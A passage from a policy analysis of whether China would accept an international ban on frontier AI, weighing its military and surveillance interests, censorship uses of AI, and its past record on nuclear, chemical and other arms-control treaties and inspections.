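An officer who opposed a ban could argue that China has more to gain from military AI than the United States does, because AI might help make up for China's shortage of combat experience and allies, neither of which it can gain quickly. Unlike American commanders, Chinese commanders have not fought recently. The United States also has allies and bases close to China, while the PLA has few bases abroad.

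The tenders fit this argument, since Probasco and colleagues found in them a persistent interest in countering American advantages, especially at sea and in space. The clearest case is submarine and anti-submarine warfare, which Jones and colleagues call a serious weakness of the Chinese navy. If future AI could reliably find American submarines, China would gain much more than the United States would from better detection of Chinese ones, which are already easier to find. A ban that prevented both advances would then preserve an American advantage.

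However, much of this offsetting does not need frontier AI. A program that recognises a submarine's sound is a small specialised model, and its accuracy probably depends more on good sensors and recordings than on general intelligence. The MIRI draft would leave the PLA free to train one. Existing models can already produce deepfakes and propaganda meant to weaken American alliances. The case for needing frontier AI is strongest for decision aids that would replace the judgement of experienced officers, but there is little evidence that even much better models could do that in a war unlike anything in their training data.

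A Chinese supporter of a ban could reply that it would prevent the worst outcome for China, a decisive American lead. If AI speeds up AI research, the gap between the two countries could grow quickly. An American system might then be able to track China's mobile missile launchers, break into its command networks and plan a strike on both. China is expanding its nuclear forces to deter the United States, and such a system could make much of the spending on them worthless.

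Even a small chance of this outcome could settle the matter. Keep the invented units, and suppose that with no ban there is a 45% chance that China ends up at −10, a 45% chance that it ends up at −20, and a 10% chance of a decisive American lead that leaves it at −150. The average is:

0.45 × (−10) + 0.45 × (−20) + 0.10 × (−150) = −28.5

A ban would hold China at −20. This would improve China's average position, although nine times out of ten it would leave China no better off or slightly worse off. A planner who put the chance of a decisive American lead at only 1% would conclude that a ban would worsen China's average position.

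On balance, a ban with effective inspections would probably leave China's military position about the same or somewhat better. Jones and colleagues note that China is producing ships, aircraft and other weapons rapidly, and the PLA can bring large numbers to a fight near its own coast. A Washington consultancy estimates that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States does (CBS News, *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*). Larger forces would matter more if neither side could use future AI to make up for having smaller ones.

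American planners can make the same calculation. Any relative advantage that China gains is a loss for the United States, so if both governments made the same forecast and cared only about relative position, one of them would always refuse to sign a ban. They could both sign if each feared that the other would win the race, or if both thought that the AI itself might get out of control.

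## Surveillance, censorship and public administration

China's police, censors and city governments could keep nearly all of their present AI under a ban. They would mainly give up better language models for censorship and for spotting trouble before it starts. The Communist Party might mind this less than one would expect, because more capable AI could also weaken its control over what people read and do.

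### What the systems run on

The most detailed recent account is *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that advises the Australian government. The report is strongly critical of Beijing, and the Human Rights Foundation paid for it. But it relies largely on Chinese procurement documents, state media and job advertisements. These are good evidence of what officials want and buy, and weaker evidence of how well the systems work, since officials and suppliers both tend to exaggerate.

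Camera networks with face recognition use computer vision, a kind of AI already in wide commercial use by the early 2020s. Police combine the cameras with phone trackers and biometric databases. After the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, officers traced and visited even people who had covered their faces and never dealt with the police.

Many cities feed their cameras and sensors into a "city brain", a control centre that local departments share. The one in Shanghai's Pudong district tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to waste disposal, and by 2021 it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras. One town in the district ordered a system from Baidu to recognise illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. The police ministry's newspaper reported that Hangzhou's city brain matched a man in the street to a known fugitive, and that officers arrested him within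 17 minutes.

Language models came later. Hangzhou added DeepSeek-R1 to its city brain in February 2025, and many police bureaus announced similar plans that year. One bureau in Gansu province said its system analysed suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where to send officers. Ryan and colleagues judged that such uses were still at an early stage.

Courts and prosecutors use both old and new software. Shanghai's "206 System", built by the voice-recognition company iFlyTek, combines data from police, prosecutors and courts. It weighs more than 50 factors, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history, to advise on arrest and bail. Shanghai prosecutors also use language models to recommend sentences, and a prosecutor who wants a more lenient sentence than the model recommends must explain why. In Shenzhen, a similar system drafts judgments in civil and commercial cases for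 the judge to confirm.

Censorship software in China scans online posts, blocks obvious violations and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers, who deal with satire, coded language and shifts in what the party allows. Because Chinese law requires every platform to censor its own users, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance can sell their censorship software to smaller companies.

Chatbots censor too. Ryan and colleagues asked Chinese and American models to describe politically sensitive pictures, such as photographs of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The Chinese models more often refused or left out the sensitive details. They sometimes refused even when running on American servers, so at least some of the censorship is in the models. In *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (Inter Press Service, 2026), Ryan calls the wider practice "informational gaslighting"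 because users may not notice that anything is missing.

### Does surveillance AI reduce protest?

The best evidence that any of this works comes from *AI-tocracy*, a study by four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). It combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with a government database of nearly three million purchases, and identified 28,023 contracts between face-recognition companies and police or other security agencies.

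Local governments bought more of this AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area the size of a large city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

It was harder to measure whether the AI then reduced protest. Places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused unrest. The economists instead used the weather, which police cannot control. Some conditions, such as thunderstorms, affect how likely people are to gather when there is unrest elsewhere in China. The economists could therefore test whether the same weather favourable to protest produced less unrest in prefectures that already had more AI.

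One standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. If good protest weather would normally bring 20 extra incidents, a prefecture with that much more AI would see about 15 extra. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools did not reduce unrest, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

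The estimated reduction is 28% with all the economists' controls included, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 54%. Beraja and colleagues say their findings do not mean China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

The purchases also helped the suppliers. Within two years of its first police contract after local unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Many were for commercial customers, and the company's chance of starting to export tripled. One likely reason is that police contracts give companies access to large amounts of government data.

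The study counts contracts, so it shows what happened when police bought more face recognition, not what better technology would be worth to Beijing. It also stops before language models became useful. Police have bought much more since then, and the next purchase may add less than the first. The lockdown protests of 2022 broke out despite all the cameras, which were more useful to police for finding the protesters afterwards.

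Police spending would still lead to innovation under a ban, because most police software is specialised. A company could still use police data to build a better system for counting pedestrians or finding lost children, though it could not use those contracts to develop a more capable general model.

### What police and censors would keep

Face recognition takes very little computing power to train. Suppose a network needs 25 billion operations to process one face, training takes three times as many, and engineers show it 50 million faces 20 times each:

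3 × (2.5 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^7) × 20 = 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP

That is less than 1% of the amount the MIRI draft would require a developer to report. In any case, police already have trained models and could run them indefinitely.

Running the models on a whole district's cameras takes more hardware. If each of Pudong's 290,000 cameras sent one face a second to a data centre, recognising them would take about 7 × 10^15 operations a second, which 18 H100s could supply at 40% of their peak speed. The MIRI draft's limit for undeclared clusters is 16 H100s, and the real system does much more than recognise faces. The security services might therefore have to let foreign inspectors into some of their data centres, which they would probably hate. They could avoid some inspections by having the cameras process images themselves.

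| Function | What it runs on | Effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces and vehicles | Small vision models and databases | Kept |
| City management | Sensors, vision models, ordinary software, some language models | Kept; better coordination delayed |
| Courts and prosecutors | Scoring software and existing language models | Kept |
| Online censorship | Word lists, language models and human reviewers | Kept, but with more human reviewers than better models would need |
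| Monitoring minority languages | Language models trained on scarce text | Mostly kept; improvement slower |
| Predicting crime and unrest | Records linked across many agencies | Largest loss |

The table assumes that existing models and chips stay available. Under a strict ban, servers would wear out without being replaced, and new cameras might have to do without AI chips. Governments would also have to decide whether the small processor in a camera counts as an AI chip.

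Public administration would lose little. The State Council wants AI's role in governance to be "significantly enhanced" by 2027, and existing models can draft letters, sort complaints and summarise case files. Software launched in April 2025 reportedly cut the time prosecutors in Anhui province spend reviewing certain cases by 50% to 70%. A smarter model might save more time, but it would hardly change verdicts, because Chinese courts acquit very few defendants (only 418 in 2024).

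### Where better models would help most

Censors would gain from a model that understood jokes and allusions as well as a politically alert person does, but the saving in wages would be trivial for a large platform. A platform with 100 million posts a day whose software sends 1% of them to people would need about 1,000 reviewers on any given day, if each checked 1,000 posts. Ryan and colleagues found that such jobs usually pay 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month. At 4,500 yuan, the wages would total about 54 million yuan a year, and a model that sent only 0.1% of posts to reviewers would save about 49 million of that.

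Better models would help more with speed, private messages and languages that few reviewers can read. The Chinese government is paying for models that monitor content in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because commercial models handle these languages poorly. The MIRI draft would not stop this, since training an existing model with 40 billion active parameters on 10 billion more tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, well within the limit for retraining old models. A large model trained from scratch would need advance approval, which a surveillance tool might not get.

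A ban would also hold back people trying to get around censorship filters, since better models could help them invent new euphemisms faster.

Prediction has the most room to improve, because the people police want to find are rare. Suppose that 500 people in a city of 5 million will try to organise a protest next year. A system that identifies 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will list 450 organisers and about 50,000 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred people on the list will be organisers. If a better model wrongly flagged only 0.1%, the list would shrink to about 5,500 people, about one in twelve of them organisers, and police could watch everyone on it much more closely.

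Nobody knows whether more capable AI could make predictive policing reliable, since a person's records may not reveal what they intend to do. Police agencies would also have to share their data, which Chinese officials consider an unsolved problem. And a government that tolerates mistakes has less need for a better model. In Xinjiang, for example, early police software wrongly classified some people as high risk, and officers had orders to follow it without question.

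### Why the party might welcome a limit

The Chinese Communist Party worries about what AI will output. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers and users to "adhere to core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites people to subvert state power, according to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. Under a 2025 national standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of test questions on forbidden topics and fewer than 5% of those on permitted ones. A related set of test questions classifies "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

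Even a model that meets the standard could give many forbidden answers. More than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026. If each of them asked one question a day, and one question in a thousand was on a forbidden topic, a model that refused 95% of the forbidden questions would answer 25,000 of them a day. Providers can add filters that catch some of these answers.

Models with open weights are harder to control, because anyone who runs one on their own computer can remove the filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models this way. He says the party treats advanced AI as an instrument of political control, but publishing the weights gives up some of that control. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Ministry of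 State Security warned about another gap, "relay stations" that give users access to many models through one service.

AI agents are also harder to censor, because a censor who checks text may miss what a program does. The Chinese government published guidelines on agents in 2026. They call for measures including access controls, limits on behaviour and audit trails, according to a ChatGPT summary in Cowhig's *Preventing AI Doomsday? PRC AI Policy* (2026), though such a summary is a weak source. The party would worry more about an agent that could organise thousands of people for its user than about a chatbot that gave a wrong answer about history.

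Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out these fears in September 2026 in the magazine of China's internet regulator. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wrote that hostile forces were using generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict cheaply. He called this "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security". He also warned about AI that finds flaws in computer systems and about Chinese users putting sensitive data into foreign AI products.

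Chen's essay does not mention human extinction, as The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) describes the essay as one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI, but Chen's main concerns were not new. According to Liu's *AI, data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure, state security chief warns*, he had warned of disinformation and AI-driven "cognitive warfare" in an earlier article for the same regulator.

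In Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI a strategic industry and security its "baseline requirement". He wants a national platform to monitor risks, stricter security reviews and new laws, but he does not ask for a halt. He also wants more research into AI chips and software. The MIRI draft would restrict some of that research. He objects to foreign technology barriers, so he would probably dislike an American veto over Chinese chipmaking.

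A ban would address only some of his fears. Existing AI can produce deepfakes, run fake accounts and find software flaws, and nobody could recall the open models. But a worldwide ban would stop an American laboratory from building a far more persuasive system or publishing its weights. Beijing cannot do that alone, because it can regulate only the models that Chinese companies make or offer in China. This is probably the strongest reason for the security services to support a ban.

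The Chinese Communist Party also has other ways to keep control. Founders and researchers at private Chinese AI companies now need permission to travel abroad, according to HRIC (2026), a human rights group. Because the party can already restrict the people who build AI, it may feel that it does not need a treaty to restrict the technology. On balance, it would probably lose little political control under a ban, and it might gain some if foreign models would otherwise have improved quickly.

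### Whose loss it would be

Beijing would count weaker surveillance as a loss when deciding whether to sign the ban, but many of the people under surveillance would see it as a benefit, as would outside critics such as Ryan and colleagues. Slower progress would be welcome to a Uyghur whose phone calls the state can now search automatically, or to a defendant whose lawyer cannot see how the software reached its advice.

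It is hard to know how most Chinese people feel, because objecting openly is risky. Some clearly do object. One of the most heavily censored topics in April 2026 was the backlash against a Ministry of State Security article that blamed foreign organisations for encouraging young people to "lie flat", or opt out of the race for success.

But the same systems provide services that people value. A city brain can send help to a traffic accident or get rubbish collected, and court software can shorten the wait for someone trying to recover unpaid wages. Brazil, which also has too many cases for its judges, has developed or introduced more than 140 AI programs for its courts. In China, the surveillance is difficult to remove without losing the services, because both often depend on the same cameras and databases.

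Enforcing a ban could give the Chinese state more control. The government would need a register of who owned large numbers of AI chips and what they were training, and it could cite an international agreement to justify collecting this information. Chinese police could then use a register meant for detecting dangerous training runs to find a small group running an uncensored model.

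## What China's arms control record suggests

China once accepted a freeze on a military technology in which it was well behind, when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It had finished its own series of tests by then, and refusing would have left it almost alone among the big powers. Its other decisions suggest that it joins treaties that let it keep what it has and refuses those that would stop it from catching up. An AI ban would come while China was still catching up, so the record is somewhat discouraging, though less so for a narrow ban than for the MIRI draft.

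### Six decisions on weapons

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had already carried out hundreds of tests and could continue underground, while China had yet to carry out its first. Joining would have delayed China's bomb, perhaps by years, and brought it almost nothing in return. China called the treaty a fraud and exploded its first device 14 months later. It kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980 and has never joined the treaty.

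The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids all others to acquire nuclear weapons. China is one of the five because it tested a weapon before 1967, but it attacked the treaty as discriminatory for more than twenty years. It joined in March 1992, after France, the only other recognised nuclear power still outside the treaty, had announced in 1991 that it would join. China gave up the freedom to help other countries build nuclear weapons and to sell them nuclear material without safeguards, but it kept its whole arsenal. It gained easier access to nuclear trade and some relief from its isolation after the Tiananmen killings of 1989.

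China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and ratified it in 1997. It declared old production facilities but no stockpile, so its main concession was opening its chemical industry to inspectors. In return, Chinese firms avoided the convention's limits on trade with non-members, and Japan had to destroy the chemical weapons its army left in China in 1945. Japan has since missed four deadlines for doing so, according to the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper that sets out Beijing's positions.

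**The 1996 test ban.** The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. China signed it the day it opened for signature, after carrying out 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. Neither country has ratified it.

China refused to join the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, citing its long land borders. The United States and Russia also stayed out, so refusing did little to isolate China. It instead accepted weaker rules that require anti-personnel mines to be detectable, and it had up to nine years to comply. China has also helped more than 40 countries clear mines, which won it some goodwill and did not require it to give up any of its own.

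**Three-way nuclear talks.** In 2019 and 2020 the Trump administration pressed China to join the United States and Russia in negotiating nuclear limits. China had about 320 warheads, and the other two had roughly 6,000 each. A Chinese official replied that Beijing would be happy to take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, a reduction of about 95%. A freeze at existing numbers would have made China's inferiority permanent. By refusing, China remained free to build more warheads, and it has since done so.

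### Paying China to comply

Money helped bring China into the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China was expanding its production of refrigerators and did not want to pay for costlier substitutes. It joined in 1991, after rich countries had agreed to set up a fund for poorer members and give them ten extra years to comply. Staying out would also have exposed China to trade restrictions. It has received more than $1 billion from the fund.

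This case resembles an AI ban more than most weapons treaties do, because it meant giving up a useful civilian product. But the payments were tiny compared with what China might lose from a ban on advanced AI. A billion dollars is about 7 billion yuan. Under the MIRI draft, China could lose 900 to 1,200 billion yuan of output in the first year from falling exports of AI hardware alone, more than a hundred times as much. No foreign government would pay that in cash, so compensation would have to take another form, such as access to chips that American export controls now restrict.

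China's compliance with the Montreal Protocol was good but imperfect. Scientists using air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan found that eastern China's annual emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas used in making foam, had risen by about 7,000 tonnes after 2012. Emissions fell again after the findings became public and the authorities cracked down. Small factories looking for a cheaper ingredient probably caused the increase without Beijing's approval. Small AI clusters could also operate without its approval, but a hidden training run releases no gas that sensors in another country could detect.

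### Learning, pressure or low cost

*Keeping Pace with the Times*, an article in the journal *International Security*, points out that many scholars approach these decisions with a theory of arms control based on American and Soviet experience. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals of similar strength who traded limits. China has more often had to decide whether to accept a treaty that stronger countries wanted.

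In "Learning versus Adaptation" (1996), the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether China's leaders had changed their basic beliefs about security, for example by coming to think that limits on weapons make China safer. He called such a change "learning", as opposed to "adaptation", which meant new tactics in pursuit of the old aims. He found mostly adaptation. The distinction matters for an AI ban because a government that had only adapted might cheat or leave once the pressure eased.

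In a later book, *Social States* (2008), Johnston put more weight on social pressure. Chinese diplomats and leaders want other governments to see China as a responsible major power, and they dislike public shaming. On this account, pressure grows with the size of the audience, so a treaty with 150 supporters puts much more pressure on Beijing than an American proposal with identical terms.

Evan Medeiros's *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (2001) recounts how arms control became a small but growing part of relations between China and the United States from the early 1980s. Medeiros, who later advised President Obama on Asia, argues in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) that American incentives and sanctions did much to change what China exported. In 1997, for instance, China promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and Washington then put into effect a civilian nuclear agreement with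 China that it had held up since 1985.

Medeiros's explanation works best for exports, where China gave up sales and the United States had something to offer. American influence also depends on how the two countries are getting along on other issues. China left five-power talks on arms sales to the Middle East after the United States sold fighter jets to Taiwan in 1992, and it suspended nuclear talks with Washington in July 2024, again over arms for Taiwan. Similar disputes could disrupt an AI agreement that needed daily cooperation between the two governments.

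A more cynical view is that China signs only treaties that require it to give up little. This explains most of the cases above, since the 1963 ban would have required China to give up a great deal and the NPT required little. But it doesn't explain the timing. China could have kept its weapons under the NPT in 1968, just as it did in 1992. By 1992, however, France was joining, and China was isolated and wanted foreign technology. How much China would have to give up seems to determine which treaties it will consider, while outside pressure has more to do with when it signs.

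### The test ban as the hard case

The 1996 test ban is the best evidence against the cynical view, because it locked in China's arsenal when it was smaller and less tested than America's. China had about 230 warheads, while the United States had some 11,000. American scientists also had data from over twenty times as many explosions, and much better supercomputers for simulating new ones. Washington restricted the sale of such computers to China, as it now restricts AI chips.

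Johnston thought at the time that treaties could hold China back. In *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* (2009), first printed in 1996, he estimated that China had the technical capacity to make its nuclear forces two to three times as large. He wrote that whether it did so would depend on its arms control commitments, military doctrine and resources, and on American decisions.

China was under heavy outside pressure to stop nuclear testing. In May 1995 the members of the NPT agreed to extend it indefinitely, partly in return for a promise that a test ban would follow by the end of 1996. China tested again within days. Japan suspended most of its grants to China after another test that August. France finished its final series of tests in January 1996, leaving China as the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers still testing.

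Those who think China signed because it was giving up little would point out that it kept testing until it was ready. It carried out six tests during the negotiations, the last on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before it signed. By then it probably had the smaller warheads it wanted for its next missiles. It also didn't need to match American designs. *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, a dissertation on Chinese nuclear policy, describes a "minimalist conception of deterrence", in which a modest force that can strike back is enough.

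The treaty also left China another way to become stronger, since it bans nuclear explosions but does not limit the number of warheads. China went from about 230 warheads to about 600 by 2025, using designs it had already tested and without any known nuclear explosion. That is 2.6 times as many, within the range Johnston had thought possible. American officials have questioned whether China has kept strictly to the ban, and Beijing denies breaking it.

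Both explanations are partly right. The ban cost China something, and it signed under pressure, but only after its scientists had time to finish.

A narrow AI ban would work much like the test ban. China would stop developing better general models, but it could run more copies of existing ones on better chips. The MIRI draft would be more like a test ban combined with limits on missiles and missile factories, because it also restricts chip output, chip research and sales of chipmaking machines. China has never accepted an arms control agreement that broad.

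An AI freeze might be less unequal than the nuclear test ban China signed. The largest American companies have about eight times as much AI computing power as China, whereas the United States had conducted about twenty times as many nuclear tests. The comparison is crude, since tests add up over decades and chips wear out in a few years, but it shows that being behind would not by itself stop China from signing.

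If Beijing behaved as it did in the 1990s, it would negotiate slowly while its companies trained one more generation of models. But American companies would probably make better use of the extra months. China may well be better off with a fixed early date for the freeze, even though it would find that harder to accept.

### The 2025 white paper and a growing arsenal

Beijing published its latest arms control white paper in November 2025, 20 years after the previous one. *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, notes that it was also the first Chinese statement on nuclear policy since the rapid expansion of China's forces became public. The white paper promises to keep nuclear capabilities at "the minimum level required for national security", which is hard to reconcile with that expansion. The US Department of Defense expects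 China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. If the minimum can rise from 230 warheads to 1,000, the promise does little to limit China's forces, although Beijing could reply that better American missile defences have raised the number it needs.

The State Council Information Office says that the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts first, and that China would join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". It gives no figure for how far those arsenals would have to fall. It also criticises "a certain country", clearly the United States, for leaving two missile treaties. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to ask what would keep the United States in an AI agreement.

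Outside analysts wanted more detail about China's nuclear arsenal, but Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks such transparency was never likely. Beijing argues that openness about intentions matters most and that each country should decide for itself what else to reveal. A small nuclear power also has a practical reason for secrecy, because an enemy that knows where its missiles are can destroy them. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) also traces disagreements over transparency measures to different American and Chinese assumptions about international relations.

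China's preference for being open about its intentions rather than its capabilities is a serious problem for an AI ban, because other countries could put little trust in a promise not to build superintelligence unless they could also count China's chips.

### Pledges and votes on military AI

China's most specific promise on military AI came in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and President Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a political statement without inspections or penalties. China probably gave up nothing by making it, since it is hard to imagine a Communist Party leader wanting to hand that decision to a machine.

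A year later, China abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on a broader version, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The December 2025 resolution demanded human control over "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", the United Nations reports. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it.

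The difference in wording may explain China's caution. The Lima statement covers only the decision to fire, while the resolution also covers the systems that gather information and pass on orders. China wants to improve its early warning of an attack, and Chinese writing on nuclear AI stresses early warning, according to a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network that the Indian think tank ORF reproduces. By abstaining, China avoided committing itself and still looked more cooperative than the six nuclear-armed states that voted no.

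China takes a similar approach to autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. It has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on their use. But its 2022 proposal would prohibit only weapons with a list of extreme features, including killing indiscriminately and being impossible to switch off once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, and China would remain free to develop nearly everything else. The proposal therefore supports the view that China prefers commitments that require it to give up little.

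In November 2025, 156 states voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 5 voted against and 8 abstained, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). China had abstained on the first such resolution in 2023. A separate round of talks ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop rules by 2028. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to Russian opposition. As long as Russia or the United States blocks stronger rules, China can sound supportive without deciding what it would sign.

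The white paper's promise that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" sets no limit that anyone could check. The same sentence says that China is advancing its "military intelligence", meaning military uses of AI, in line with its own needs.

### Which inspections China accepts

By the end of 2024, China had admitted foreign inspectors 701 times under the Chemical Weapons Convention, including 508 inspections at civilian industrial sites, according to the State Council Information Office. The total is higher than any other member's and averages about 25 a year. The common claim that China would never accept on-site inspection is therefore wrong.

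Challenge inspections are visits at short notice to a place where another country suspects cheating. In the chemical weapons negotiations, China feared that rivals would use them to spy, and it wanted an international council to approve each one. Under the final text, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, though no member country has ever requested one.

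China did better in the test ban talks. The United States wanted inspections to require a simple majority of the treaty's 51-member council (26 votes), while China wanted two-thirds (34). They settled on 30. China also objected to inspections based on intelligence from individual countries, because the United States has far more satellites and spies. It later accepted evidence from satellites and similar equipment, but not from espionage. None of these inspections can happen until the treaty enters into force.

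China has been less interested in verification where the United States has the lead. China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but left verification to a possible later agreement. A UN resolution on the broader goal of preventing an arms race in space passed by 177 to 2 in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows UN votes. China also supports an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected one in 2001, so China's willingness to accept such inspections has not been tested.

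The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would give China more control over challenge inspections than it has ever had. Inspections would require consensus in the Executive Council, so Beijing could block any on its own territory. If China agreed to one, it would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only inspectors whom both it and the requesting country had approved. The draft caps these inspections at 20 per country each year.

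That veto would make the inspections nearly useless against a government that was cheating. The draft relies much more on permanent monitoring, which would be harder for China to accept:

- Inspectors or their equipment would stay at every large AI cluster, and an American on site would have to approve each medium-sized training run.
- American auditors could work inside selected Chinese research organisations.
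- American officials could interview Chinese AI researchers, although Chinese officials might sit in.
- Each country could gather its own intelligence, including by intercepting signals and by cyber operations, and the other would promise not to interfere.
- Other members would have to offer asylum to Chinese whistleblowers and their families.

The Soviet Union accepted something like the first of these in 1987, when it agreed to let American inspectors live outside a missile plant for 13 years. China has no such precedent. The asylum rule might be the hardest for China to accept, since it already makes some AI founders and researchers ask permission to travel abroad. The rule also contradicts the position on espionage that China defended in 1996.

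Scher and colleagues allow for more automated checks and less foreign access at sensitive sites. Negotiators could extend that approach by replacing some American inspectors with inspectors from countries both sides trust. China's experience with chemical inspections suggests it would prefer routine visits by an international body, under rules that apply to everyone.

### The cases compared

The table gives rough judgements for the seven cases and for two versions of an AI ban.

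| Agreement | Cost to China | Equal obligations? | China's own programme at the time | Rewards and pressure | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban: refused | Very high | On paper; favoured those who had tested | About to test its first bomb | Few | Each country's own sensors |
| NPT, 1992: joined | Low | No; favoured China | Arsenal already built | Nuclear trade, less isolation | Few inspections inside China |
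| Chemical weapons, 1997: joined | Low to moderate | Yes | No declared stockpile | Trade, Japanese clean-up | Frequent routine inspections |
| Test ban, 1996: signed only | Moderate | On paper; favoured those who had tested more | Final series just finished | Strong pressure, American tests also end | Sensors; inspections not in force |
| Landmine ban, 1997: refused | Moderate | Yes | Large stockpile that the army wanted | Weak, with the US and Russia outside | Mostly national reports |
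| Three-way talks, 2020: refused | High | Never settled | Expansion starting | Few | Never settled |
| Montreal Protocol, 1991: joined | Moderate | No; easier for China | Production growing | Over $1 billion, access to trade | Reports and air monitoring |
| Narrow AI ban | Moderate | On paper; favours the leader | Catching up | American development also stops | Monitoring of large training runs |
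| MIRI draft | High | On paper; China gets a veto | Catching up | As above, plus possible chip imports | Permanent foreign monitoring |

Equal treatment matters less to China than its diplomats suggest. China joined two unequal agreements that gave it good terms, and refused to join the landmine treaty even though it applies the same rules to every member. China would probably accept a privileged seat on a two-country council, even though the white paper rejects attempts to replace the UN as the forum for arms control. China could describe the council as a first step towards a UN agreement.

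Timing better distinguishes the limits China accepted from those it refused. China refused to limit its nuclear weapons in 1963 and 2020, when it was about to build up its arsenal, and accepted the test ban when it had just finished testing. It accepted the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals while production was still growing, but it received money and extra time to comply. AI development has no obvious point at which China would be finished. Government planners who mainly want to spread existing AI might think today's models are good enough, but the heads of the leading Chinese AI companies would not.

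The pattern rests on seven cases, and other analysts could code several of them differently. It is better evidence of which clauses would cause trouble than of how likely China would be to sign.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI has far larger civilian uses than anything China has given up for arms control. A nuclear explosion is almost useless outside war. During the test ban talks, China did argue for a right to "peaceful nuclear explosions", for instance to dig canals, but it dropped the demand in 1996 and lost little by doing so, because no Chinese ministry or company depended on such explosions. Many Chinese ministries and companies now depend on AI, and they would want a say in whether China accepted a ban.

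The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a factory to make a chemical for pesticides but not for poison gas, and inspectors check which it is doing. Regulating by purpose doesn't work for advanced AI, because the danger that worries advocates of a ban comes from the capability itself. A more capable general model might discover drugs and also escape human control. A ban would therefore prohibit some training runs with entirely peaceful purposes.

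This would conflict with one of China's most consistent positions. Yicai reported that on 4 December 2026 the Foreign Ministry welcomed the UN's fourth adoption of a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology, which it linked to AI, and condemned export controls as a "technological iron curtain". China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports that a Chinese official made a similar appeal at the UN in October. Many developing countries agree with China on this. The social pressure that Johnston describes could therefore work against a ban, if those countries saw the ban as a way for rich countries to keep the best AI to themselves.

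The NPT offers a way to answer that complaint, because it promises members access to civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb. An AI ban could similarly promise cheap access to existing models and chips, which China might be glad to supply. But giving up nuclear weapons doesn't reduce the electricity a country gets from its nuclear power stations, whereas giving up more capable AI means losing whatever that AI would have done for its hospitals and factories.

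China is also much stronger than it was in the 1990s, when it wanted foreign investment, technology and acceptance, so sanctions and aid would influence it less today. But it was too weak then to get the United States to restrain itself much in return. Now, unlike in 1963, it could ask Washington to stop building something that Washington badly wants.

Nuclear weapons also threaten mainly the people they are aimed at. If the advocates of a ban are right, superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as any other, which would give China a reason to stop that it did not have in any earlier arms control case.

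## How Beijing describes the risk of losing control of AI

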